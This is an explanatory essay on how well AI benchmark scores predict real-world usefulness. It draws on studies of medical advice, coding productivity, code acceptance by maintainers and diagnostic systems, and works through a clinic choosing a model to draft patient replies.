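If two benchmarks both have a steepness of 1, a model with a capability of 2 has an expected score of 88% on the one with difficulty 0 and 27% on the one with difficulty 3. Another model that was tested only on the harder benchmark and scored 50% must have a capability of about 3. The method can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks. An ordinary average can't do this fairly, because it would overrate a model tested only on easy benchmarks. The method also copes well with saturation, since a harder benchmark can be added to the scale without making older results useless.

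The data determine the weights in this system, so nobody has to decide that coding deserves 25%. A benchmark that is far too easy or too hard for a model reveals little about its capability, because the expected score is close to 100% or 0% across a wide range of capability levels. A benchmark of about the right difficulty, with scores that rise steeply with capability, has much more influence on the estimate. The selection of benchmarks still matters, because if half of them test mathematics, the scale will lean towards mathematics.

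The larger drawback is the assumption that one number per model is enough. The formula gives two models with the same capability the same expected score on every benchmark, so if one is better at coding and the other at writing, it treats both differences as error. Zhu's results suggest that a single number is a reasonable approximation for capability tests across a wide range of models. It would be a bad way to summarise refusal and over-refusal, because doing better on one usually means doing worse on the other.

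### Are rankings steadier than scores?

If a model's exact score depends so much on the test, its rank among other models may be safer to rely on. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" according to Quanta Magazine, has studied this question with several colleagues.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Hardt treated each task in a benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate, so that combining tasks runs into the difficulties Arrow's theorem describes for elections. They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much the ranking of models differs from task to task, and its instability by how much the overall ranking changes after alterations that shouldn't matter, such as adding an irrelevant model. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that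 combine rankings, the more diverse ones were less stable.

The example of P and Q shows why this should happen. If the writing test were marked out of 50 instead of 100, P would have 80 and 30, and Q would have 70 and 36. A plain average would put P ahead by 55 to 53, even though both models' answers were the same as before. If P had led on both tests, changing the scale could not have changed the order. A composite of tests that all agree is therefore very stable, but each extra test adds little information. Tests that measure different things add more, but they also make the overall order depend more on how someone combines the scores.

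Hardt's work on images is more favourable to rankings. For *ImageNot*, also from 2024, Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built a collection of pictures as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it. They trained well-known image-recognition designs from scratch on it and found that the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, though their accuracy differed. This goes further than the earlier attempts to rebuild ImageNet's test set by its original method, because the new pictures weren't meant to resemble the old ones.

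Every design in that experiment had the same training data, which isn't true of language models. One developer may have trained its model on thousands of questions in the style of a certain benchmark, and another on none. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested whether this difference explains why benchmarks disagree. They gave 61 language models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. The rankings then agreed much better across benchmarks, and a single factor explained nearly all of the scores.

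This suggests that many disagreements between capability tests come from differences in the models' preparation rather than in their underlying potential. The result is most useful to a company that plans to train a model further on its own data, since it needs to know which model will be best afterward. But most people use a model as its developer released it. If the model has had little practice with contracts, a law firm will get worse contracts from it, however well it might have done with more training.

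## Whether scores predict what happens when people use a model

A law firm could test models on contracts like its own and still not know whether the top-scoring model would help its lawyers write better contracts. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as the quality of a finished contract or a patient's recovery. Zhu predicted scores on one benchmark from scores on eleven others, but because all twelve were tests, the result doesn't show whether scores predict outcomes outside them.

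As with ImageNet, a score may show which of two models is better but not how often either will succeed. A company deciding whether to pay for an upgrade also needs to know how much ten extra points would improve results in use.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from the longer-term effects of people using it. Benchmarks measure the outputs, and the paper argues that their biggest weakness is leaving out how people interpret those outputs and act on them.

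### From an answer to a result

Suppose a man with high blood pressure asks a model whether coffee is good for him. For the answer to help him, he has to mention his blood pressure or the model has to ask about it, and the model then has to give sound advice. He has to understand that advice, which is harder if the warning comes sixth in a list of eight points. He also has to act on it, which is harder because he likes coffee.

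If a good result requires all of this, its probability is

P(good result) = P(says) × P(replies) × P(understands) × P(acts)

where each term is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones did. With invented values of 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the man has a 34% chance of a good result. A new model that raised the second value from 0.9 to 0.99 would make a tenth as many errors on a benchmark that supplied all the facts, but his chance would rise only to 37%. A model that was no more accurate than the old one, but asked about his health and put the warning first, might raise the first value to 0.9 and the third to 0.8. His chance would then be 58%.

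The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because people sometimes know the answer already or notice that the model is wrong.

Most benchmarks test only the model's reply, and testers usually get that reply through an API, the connection that software developers use. Most people instead use a chatbot app, to which the company may add its own instructions and tools. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) concludes that API scores do not reliably predict how a model performs in chatbot apps.

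### Medical advice for the public

The best-known test of what happens when people use a model is a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks. The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, read medical scenarios written by doctors and imagined having the symptoms. They had to name possible causes and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

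When the models received the full text of the scenarios, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group, which did not use the models, did better, at 47.0%.

The gap between the models alone and people using them was smaller for choosing what to do. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time and people using them less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. This choice matters more to a patient than the name of the illness, and the models weren't very good at it even when given all the facts. Their near-perfect results on naming conditions would have been a poor guide to the quality of their advice about where to go, even without members of the public involved.

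GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, compared with about 95% for the models working from the full text. Roughly half of the loss therefore came before or during the model's reply, and the other half came afterwards, when people had to choose among its suggestions. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, wrote about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion. In another scenario, two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

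Bean, Payne and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, well above either group of real people. A developer who had tested only with simulated users would have expected the chatbots to beat a search engine, but with real people they did worse.

The participants weren't ill. Someone with a real pain in the side can describe it without consulting a scenario, and might read the answer more carefully. But a frightened person may be worse at both, so it is hard to tell whether the artificial setting made the results better or worse.

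### Exam questions as conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made a tighter comparison by testing models, and people using models, on the same questions. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Workers earned a ten-cent bonus for each right answer and could prompt the model however they liked.

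Leaderboards often make a model answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Scores obtained this way differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. When the model received the same question and options but could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points. About half of the gap therefore came from the single-letter format, which nobody would use in a chat, rather than from users.

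The remaining gap was large for individual questions. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and people's accuracy with its help was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been at least 0.88 if the two had differed only by chance.

Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user more or less copies out the question, the model answers and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which a user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts without a user. GPT-4o had told the user the right answer in only 36% of them. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the user had asked a vaguer question or left out a number the problem needed. Users lost fewer right answers at the later steps than users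 in the medical study did, probably because copying a stated answer is easier than deciding which of three illnesses fits.

Conversation also helped. Some workers tried each question themselves before turning to the model, which then corrected 54% of their wrong answers and led them to change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Users sometimes got the right answer with a model's help on questions the model almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of these cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation because of something in the user's wording.

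GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by 25 points. People using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. A company that wants a model small enough to run on a phone might accept losing 5 points but not 25.

Chang and colleagues also tested simulated users and found that they don't always predict real users' results better than a plain benchmark does. The simulated users made too few human mistakes and overestimated how well people would do. With GPT-4o, their accuracy on each question had a correlation of 0.41 with that of real users, lower than the 0.49 from giving GPT-4o the question directly. Training the simulator on real conversations raised the correlation to 0.63. With Llama, the trained simulator reached 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the question alone.

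These were exam questions with one right answer, which ought to be the easiest case for a benchmark. Both models date from 2024.

### Do coding scores forecast faster work?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from twelve open-source software projects. A model writes code to resolve each issue, and automated tests check the result. In early 2025 the best models could resolve about half of the issues unaided, so people might have expected them to save programmers a lot of time.

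Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

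Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The result is less strange once we count the time spent explaining the task and checking the output. Suppose a programmer would need an hour to fix a bug alone, and needs half an hour to explain it to a model and check its code. If the code is no good, she starts over and fixes the bug herself. When the model succeeds a share p of the time, she needs 30 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes on average. A model that succeeds 40% of the time makes her 10% slower. At 50% she breaks even, and at 80% she saves 30% of her time. The break-even point also depends on the programmer. Someone who knows the code well enough to fix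 the bug in 20 minutes would lose time even with a perfect model, because explaining and checking would still take 30.

The participants were unusual in this way, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. Earlier experiments they cite found speedups of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks. Programmers in the experiment with the 56% speedup wrote a very basic web server, a task that resembles much of the data that models are trained on.

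METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Its February update, METR (2026), covers 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both margins of error include the possibility of no change.

The true saving is probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that would have gained most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline to take part. If AI saves 5% of the time on eight tasks and 80% on two others of the same length, the average saving is 20%, but researchers will measure only 5% if the programmer holds back those two. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's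 late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found hints in METR's data that AI's benefit varied between tasks, with a speedup of 6% across the whole sample but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Surveys give much higher numbers. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers' estimates in the first trial had been.

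An accurate measure of one programmer's speed can still miss problems for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individuals' gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster. The data included no randomised comparison group, so AI may not be the only cause.

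### Code that passes the tests

One reason for the extra reviewing may be that code can pass a benchmark's tests and still be unfit to use. In a study published in March by METR (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified judged 296 pieces of AI-written code, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The code came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each piece.

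The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently turn down a fair amount of good code, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even then, about half of the models' code that had passed the tests was not acceptable. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Some of the rejected code was only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem.

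The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human solutions, which would raise the 68% figure. Programmers also normally get comments and revise their code, while each model had one attempt. METR therefore claims only that the benchmark score overstates how much of the models' first attempts a project could use, not that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

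Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that programmers usually write them to check one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail. METR had the maintainers review some code that had failed, and found this problem in one issue out of 27. Lenient tests seem to be the bigger problem, at least on SWE-bench Verified.

### A diagnostic system that asks its own questions

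A benchmark can include more of the interaction. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the project, describes the benchmark, SDBench, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The system being tested decides what to ask, which tests to pay for and when to stop. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the case file and reveals information in response to questions and test orders.

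This removes much of the advantage that the models had in the study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, where a doctor had already written down the relevant facts. MAI-DxO still found the right diagnosis in 83% of the journal cases, compared with 36% for general doctors who could consult reference materials. On a set of more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%.

The size of the lead depends on what the doctors are allowed to use. 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that doctors without reference materials got 22% of the journal cases right, so textbooks and web searches raised their score by more than half. The doctors also worked alone, and Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that no specialists or teams took part, though they normally handle cases this hard. MAI-DxO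 did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are far newer than the models in the study of medical advice. Much of its improvement came from these underlying models rather than from Microsoft's panel.

Simulated cases leave out several things that could matter a great deal. The Gatekeeper works from a complete file, whereas a patient may forget a symptom, play it down or refuse a test. No doctor had to decide whether to believe the system, and nobody had to take the treatment. The journal's cases are also unrepresentative, since editors choose them for being difficult and instructive. Suppose a system flags a rare disease in 90% of people who have it and 5% of people who don't. If half of the cases in a test involve the disease, about 95% of the flags will be correct. In a clinic where one patient in a thousand has it, fewer than 2% will be correct, and the rest could lead to unnecessary tests.

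EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation didn't show what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans to study the system in a hospital.

Some evidence suggests that diagnostic skill carries over from written cases to real ones. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes experiments at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model first released in 2024. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on actual emergency cases. It correctly suspected from one patient's medical records that lupus had inflamed the heart. This test was harder than SDBench in one way, because real records are messier than a journal's summary. But doctors had already treated these patients, so the model's answers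 couldn't affect their health.

### Have better scores brought better results?

Large differences in score have been a fair guide to which model helps people more. GPT-4o scored higher than Llama-3.1-8b on the benchmark, and people also did better with it, though by a smaller margin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored far higher on SWE-bench Verified than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers would have accepted much more of its code. While coding scores were rising fast, the programmers in METR's trials went from losing time with AI to probably saving some, although their tools and working habits also changed.

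Smaller differences in score are a worse guide. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of 95 issues and Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but the share that maintainers would accept barely changed, because much of the additional working code was badly written. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed nearly the same number, 61 and 63, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse. A team choosing between those two would have learned more from reading a dozen samples of their code than from the scores.

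It is harder to tell whether the gap between scores and results is closing. METR estimated that acceptance by maintainers improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but much the same pattern would appear if maintainers always accepted the same share of the code that passes. If that share were 55%, the gap would grow from 14 to 30 points as scores rose from 32% to 66%, the range from the oldest to the newest model in the study. That rise took about 15 months, so the gap would grow by about 12 points a year. METR's estimate is also shaky. It falls to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, for the models that led the field when they came out.

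None of these coding models is newer than September 2025, and the study of medical advice used even older models. Current models may well ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly. But *ChatBench* suggests why the gap could persist. With Llama, people did better than the model alone on 44% of the questions and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, they did better on only 15% and worse on 57%. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for users to catch and produces more right answers for them to miss, so the gap between its score and their results can widen even as their results improve.

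## How to choose what to test

Few organisations can run a randomised trial before they choose a model, and public scores are only a rough guide to results. An organisation can still learn a lot from scores if it knows which to trust, and it can test models on samples of its own work.

### How practitioners use scores

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided not to, including engineers, academics, policy researchers, a nurse and a venture capitalist. The interviewees generally used benchmarks to compare models, and low scores influenced their decisions more than high ones. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, but a good result rarely settled a decision in product development or policy.

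Drafting a reply to a patient takes medical knowledge, so a model that fails medical exam questions will probably draft bad replies. But the job also requires other abilities, so a model that passes may still draft bad ones.

Academics treated scores as more conclusive, and one said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. People in product development and policy often found even in-house benchmarks inadequate for big decisions and wanted people to try the model as well. One scientist who builds safety tests for a company refuses to combine their results into a single score, because one measure often improves while another gets worse.

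Hardy and colleagues recruited their participants partly through personal contacts, and nearly all were men. People may also describe their own decisions as more careful than they were. In the paper's appendix, the researchers labelled ten interview passages as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, and only two as describing a result that had no influence. Practitioners may therefore rely on scores more than their general remarks suggest, though some of the ten passages may come from academics.

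### What 445 benchmarks got wrong

Before relying on a public benchmark, a buyer can check how well it was built. The review by Bean and colleagues is the best guide to what to look for. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini cut these to 522. Then 29 experts accepted 445 and answered 21 questions about each. For 46 papers, two experts answered independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

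The experts also found that about 39% of the benchmarks took at least some items from data that was easy to get. This can distort results in ways that are hard to notice. The school competition AIME, for example, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that students can handle on paper. A model may do well on AIME and still fail with larger numbers. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with any estimate of uncertainty or statistical test, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance.

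Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability precisely and state which parts of it the test leaves out.
2. Stop unrelated skills, such as following a strict output format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
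5. Check whether models met the items in training, and keep some items secret.
6. Report the number of items and the uncertainty of the scores, and show how graders' opinions varied.
7. Study the mistakes that models make.
8. Explain why these tasks and this scoring rule measure the ability in question.

The paper applies the list to GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GSM8K does well on several points, because it uses newly written problems and clearly describes what it tests. But it keeps no items secret and includes no analysis of the models' mistakes. Models did significantly worse on similar new problems written by other researchers, probably because the original problems were in their training data.

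The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies publish themselves, such as HealthBench and GDPval, which are often the first ones a buyer sees. A benchmark of school mathematics could also be valid and follow all eight recommendations, but still be useless to a buyer who needs a model for something else.

### What people ask for and what benchmarks contain

Comparing a benchmark with records of real requests shows how relevant the benchmark is. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) makes this comparison and finds that climate benchmarks mostly test science and the ability to look up facts, while users want broader, practical knowledge and structured explanations. For example, a benchmark might test whether a model knows how much warming a tonne of methane causes, when a farmer wants to know what to plant if summers get drier. Some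 of the real requests came from public collections of chat logs. People who agree to share their chats may not be typical users, and most of them wrote in English.

This comparison is harder to make for AI use as a whole, because researchers sort benchmarks by ability or field, not by what the user wants to achieve. In the review by Bean and colleagues, reasoning was the largest category, with 18.5% of benchmarks, and code generation made up 5.7%. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) sorts 283 benchmarks into tests of general capabilities, specific fields and specific targets. Someone who wants help with a complaint to a landlord would have trouble finding a relevant test in either list.

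Use is also changing quickly. OpenAI's agent Codex began as a tool for programmers, but Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future, with Some Surprises* (2026) notes that people now also use it for data analysis, research and other business tasks. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that between February and the time of writing, the number of weekly business users grew 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and fivefold in engineering. Lawyers may still be a small share of users, because these multiples depend on how many people in each field used Codex to begin with. If 10 lawyers and 10,000 engineers had used it in February, the same growth would give 1,080 lawyers and 50,000 engineers.

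According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of Codex users in May 2026 gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) cites polling in which people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. Both can be true because Codex users are an unusual group, and OpenAI's figure counts people who asked for such a task, whether or not Codex succeeded.

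Epoch AI adds that most benchmarks have tested narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing a report. Exceptions include the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with a human's, and Andon Café, a real café run by an AI agent. A single café can't provide an average score, but it can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

Records of use are an incomplete guide to what to test, because people don't ask for things they believe a model can't do.

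### Tests built from an organisation's own work

OpenAI measures how well its agents do the work that its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the results from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A team that gave these agents four monitoring tasks for every coding task would see a success rate of 68%, while a team with the opposite mix would see 36%.

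Trends in records like these can be misleading. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range in October, up from 23% in March, but OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to delegate only the tasks agents are good at, and it would understate the improvement if researchers began delegating harder tasks. An organisation can avoid this problem by saving a fixed set of old tasks and giving it to each new model.

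In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam compares the longest tasks that agents can complete at least 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a person would need. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from Epoch's general index. Benchmark tasks also tend to come with complete instructions, while agents may fail at real work because they lack information a colleague would have. Even so, the success rate matters more than the cause of failure to someone deciding what to delegate.

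Some of the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed had built their own tests. One of them, an engineer, keeps the data secret and uses only providers that agree not to store it or train on it. The chief technology officer of another company decided against automated tests because the differences that mattered were too subtle, so staff judge the output themselves.

### A clinic chooses a model to draft replies to patients

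An organisation that wants its own test can work through eight steps: state the decision, describe the users and tasks, list the costly failures, sample cases, choose graders, set weights openly, report results by group, and check the scores against outcomes. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages a week from patients and wants a model to draft the replies, which nurses would correct before sending. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

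The clinic has used public medical benchmarks to cut a long list of models to two, A and B. It now has to decide whether to use A, B or neither. If it only compared the models with each other, it might buy the better one and find that nurses are faster without it.

Staff read a few hundred recent messages to describe the users and tasks. Most concern prescriptions, appointments and test results, but about 2% describe something urgent, such as chest pain. Some patients write in limited English, and some parents write on behalf of a child. The nurses are users too, and need drafts they can check quickly. In the test, the models should receive the same parts of the patient's record as they would in use.

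Staff and patients then list the failures that would do the most harm. A draft might fail to address an urgent symptom, state the wrong dose, promise an appointment that doesn't exist or be too complicated for the patient to follow. An awkward sentence is less serious because it takes up only a few seconds of a nurse's time.

A random sample of 200 messages would include only about four urgent ones, too few to show how often a model misses them. The clinic therefore adds 100 urgent messages from earlier years and analyses them separately. Even with 100 cases, a model that misses 3% of urgent messages would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes (0.97 to the power of 100). If a model makes no mistakes in n cases, the clinic can be fairly confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/n.

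Different failures need different graders. A program can compare doses with the patient's record. Doctors judge whether a draft deals properly with an urgent symptom, without knowing which model wrote it. They first have to agree whether "see a doctor soon" is good enough for chest pain, so that they apply the same standard. Patients judge whether the replies are clear. The clinic can leave some routine grading to a model, but only after checking its grades against the staff's. Nurses also time themselves correcting drafts and writing replies from scratch.

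| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse time saved per message | 2.0 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Urgent symptoms missed in the test | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Time saved per 1,000 messages | 2,000 minutes | 1,500 minutes |
| Urgent symptoms missed per 1,000 messages | 4 | 1 |

The models differ by 15 misses in the test, more than three times the standard error, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In a typical week, model A would save the nurses 500 more minutes than B but miss three more urgent symptoms. If the nurses notice 90% of the misses, an average of 0.3 more urgent symptoms a week would go unnoticed. A is therefore the better choice only if the clinic considers losing 28 hours of nursing time (500 ÷ 0.3 minutes) worse than letting one more urgent symptom go unnoticed.

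With enough cases, the clinic can measure the minutes, the missed symptoms and the share of them that nurses catch, but it has to judge how many hours of nursing a missed symptom is worth. That judgment depends on how much the clinic cares about the patient at risk compared with the other patients those hours would help. The clinic should write it down before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust it to suit a favourite model.

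Results by group may change the plan. Suppose 20 of the 100 urgent messages came from patients with limited English, and model B missed four of those but only one of the other 80. If language made no difference, at least four of the five misses would fall in this group only about once in 200 such tests. The miss rate is 5% overall but 20% for these patients, although with only 20 messages their true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. The clinic could collect more of these messages, or have nurses answer them without a draft in the meantime.

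Finally, the clinic runs a pilot in which model B drafts replies to a random half of messages and nurses answer the rest unaided. It compares the time taken, the number of patients who write back confused and how quickly urgent cases get help. Nurses may grow less careful once most drafts are good, so the clinic also plants a few faulty drafts to check that nurses still catch 90% of them. Safeguards stop these drafts from going out. When the provider updates the model, the clinic repeats the test, including some messages it has held back.

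If two people spend three minutes each on every draft, grading 300 drafts from each model takes 60 hours. Model B would save the clinic 25 hours a week, so the clinic would make up that time in less than three weeks. A doctor who gets 50 messages a week would need 48 weeks to make it up, and by then a newer model would probably have replaced B.

### Shared tests, local tests, one index or a public say

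The doctor with 50 messages a week needs a test that someone else has built. One solution is for many organisations to share a standard test, so that they can split its cost, outsiders can check it for mistakes, and everyone can compare results. One academic told Hardy and colleagues that with benchmarks "the whole community knows you measure the same thing".

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that testers publish a model's output and score for every item, instead of only the average, to make shared tests more useful to people with particular needs. The paper presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. If such a collection had good items on medicines, a doctor could compare models on those items alone, without running any tests.

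Publishing items makes it easier for them to end up in training data, though the paper argues that this problem is manageable. Shared tests also can't help with cases that nobody included. If no item resembles a worried message in limited English, the doctor can't select items that show how models handle one. Several small clinics could solve this by pooling their own cases.

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, argue for local tests. Their example is Air Canada, which had to honour a discount for bereaved travellers that its chatbot had invented. They presume that the chatbot used a GPT model, and note that even GPT-3.5 had excellent scores on general benchmarks at the time. A developer with a list of the airline's rules could have tested for this failure directly. Another language model would play difficult customers, such as a child playing pranks or a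 panicking traveller, and the developer would check the chatbot's replies against the rules. Each test would use new conversations, so a model couldn't memorise the answers.

A small company may not know how to build such a test. Saxon and colleagues therefore want a separate profession of "model metrology", named after the science of measurement. Its members would build tools that let any organisation generate a test from its own rules. Similarly, early astronomers made their own telescopes until the instruments became too complex and specialists took over. Saxon and colleagues also think specialists would have better incentives than the academics and companies that build today's benchmarks.

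Their method works best for rules that a program can check. Deciding whether a vague reply amounts to promising a discount may take a person or a model judge, and no list of rules covers whether the reply was kind. Simulated customers may also behave differently from real ones, as simulated patients and students have in other studies. A stronger model might well have invented fewer discounts, so one incident doesn't show that general scores are useless.

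For many everyday purposes, a general index is enough. An office worker who wants help with emails can choose a model near the top and probably lose little. The best argument for an index is that scores in different fields are highly correlated, so an index may also indicate how good a model is at tasks that have no benchmark.

How well an index of benchmark scores predicts performance in an untested field depends on why the scores are correlated. Epoch AI considers two explanations. Companies may improve their models in one field after another, for example by buying training data for each. The index would then be a poor guide to a field they had neglected, such as replies to patients in a minority language. Or the models may have a general ability that would help in neglected fields too. Epoch AI has some evidence for general ability. Models have got better at puzzles from a game that Epoch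 AI keeps secret, and they write large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. It is less clear whether this ability extends to tasks that are hard to check.

Epoch AI also uses its index to ask whether progress is accelerating and how far some developers are behind the leaders. The essay *General capability* objects that benchmark scores may show only which model is better, not by how much. If an index rises from 50 to 60 one year and from 60 to 75 the next, progress has accelerated only if a point represents the same amount of ability throughout the scale. A buyer deciding whether five more points justify twice the price faces a similar problem. Epoch AI calls its work on combining benchmarks "just an early attempt". In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a staff member suggests that benchmarks may answer a shrinking share of people's questions even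 as they provide more information in total.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, are more concerned with who decides what counts as good. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that ordinary social arrangements can oppress people without anyone intending it. In their view, benchmarks oppress people in four ways. Researchers work to raise scores on tests they didn't choose, while large companies get most of the profit. Researchers who can't afford the computing power or study less common languages receive little recognition. Users have to take rankings on trust because they can't check or challenge them. The standards of a few Western institutions come to seem neutral, which makes everyone else's look like special cases.

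Letting the public vote on a site like Arena doesn't solve this problem, according to Branford and Kraft. Voters can choose between two answers but can't debate the standards, and companies use the votes as free labour to improve their products. Branford and Kraft want regulators to provide places where the people affected by a system can repeatedly discuss and contest how testers evaluate it, in each setting where it is used.

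Parts of this argument seem exaggerated. "Oppression" is a strong word for requiring researchers to report standard scores, and shared tests have helped outsiders prove that their methods work. Branford and Kraft rely on theory and other people's studies, and don't measure how common these harms are. A public meeting is a bad way to find out whether a dose is safe, and the people who attend may not represent those who don't.

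In a decision like the clinic's, patients bear the risk of a missed symptom and nurses do the extra work, while the manager who chooses the model has neither burden. Patients and nurses therefore have a good claim to help decide how many hours of extra work are justified to avoid one missed symptom. Two people interviewed by Hardy and colleagues described ways to give others a say in such decisions. One let experts change a rubric and see how the scores changed, and the other recommended involving the community in choosing both the tasks and the measures.

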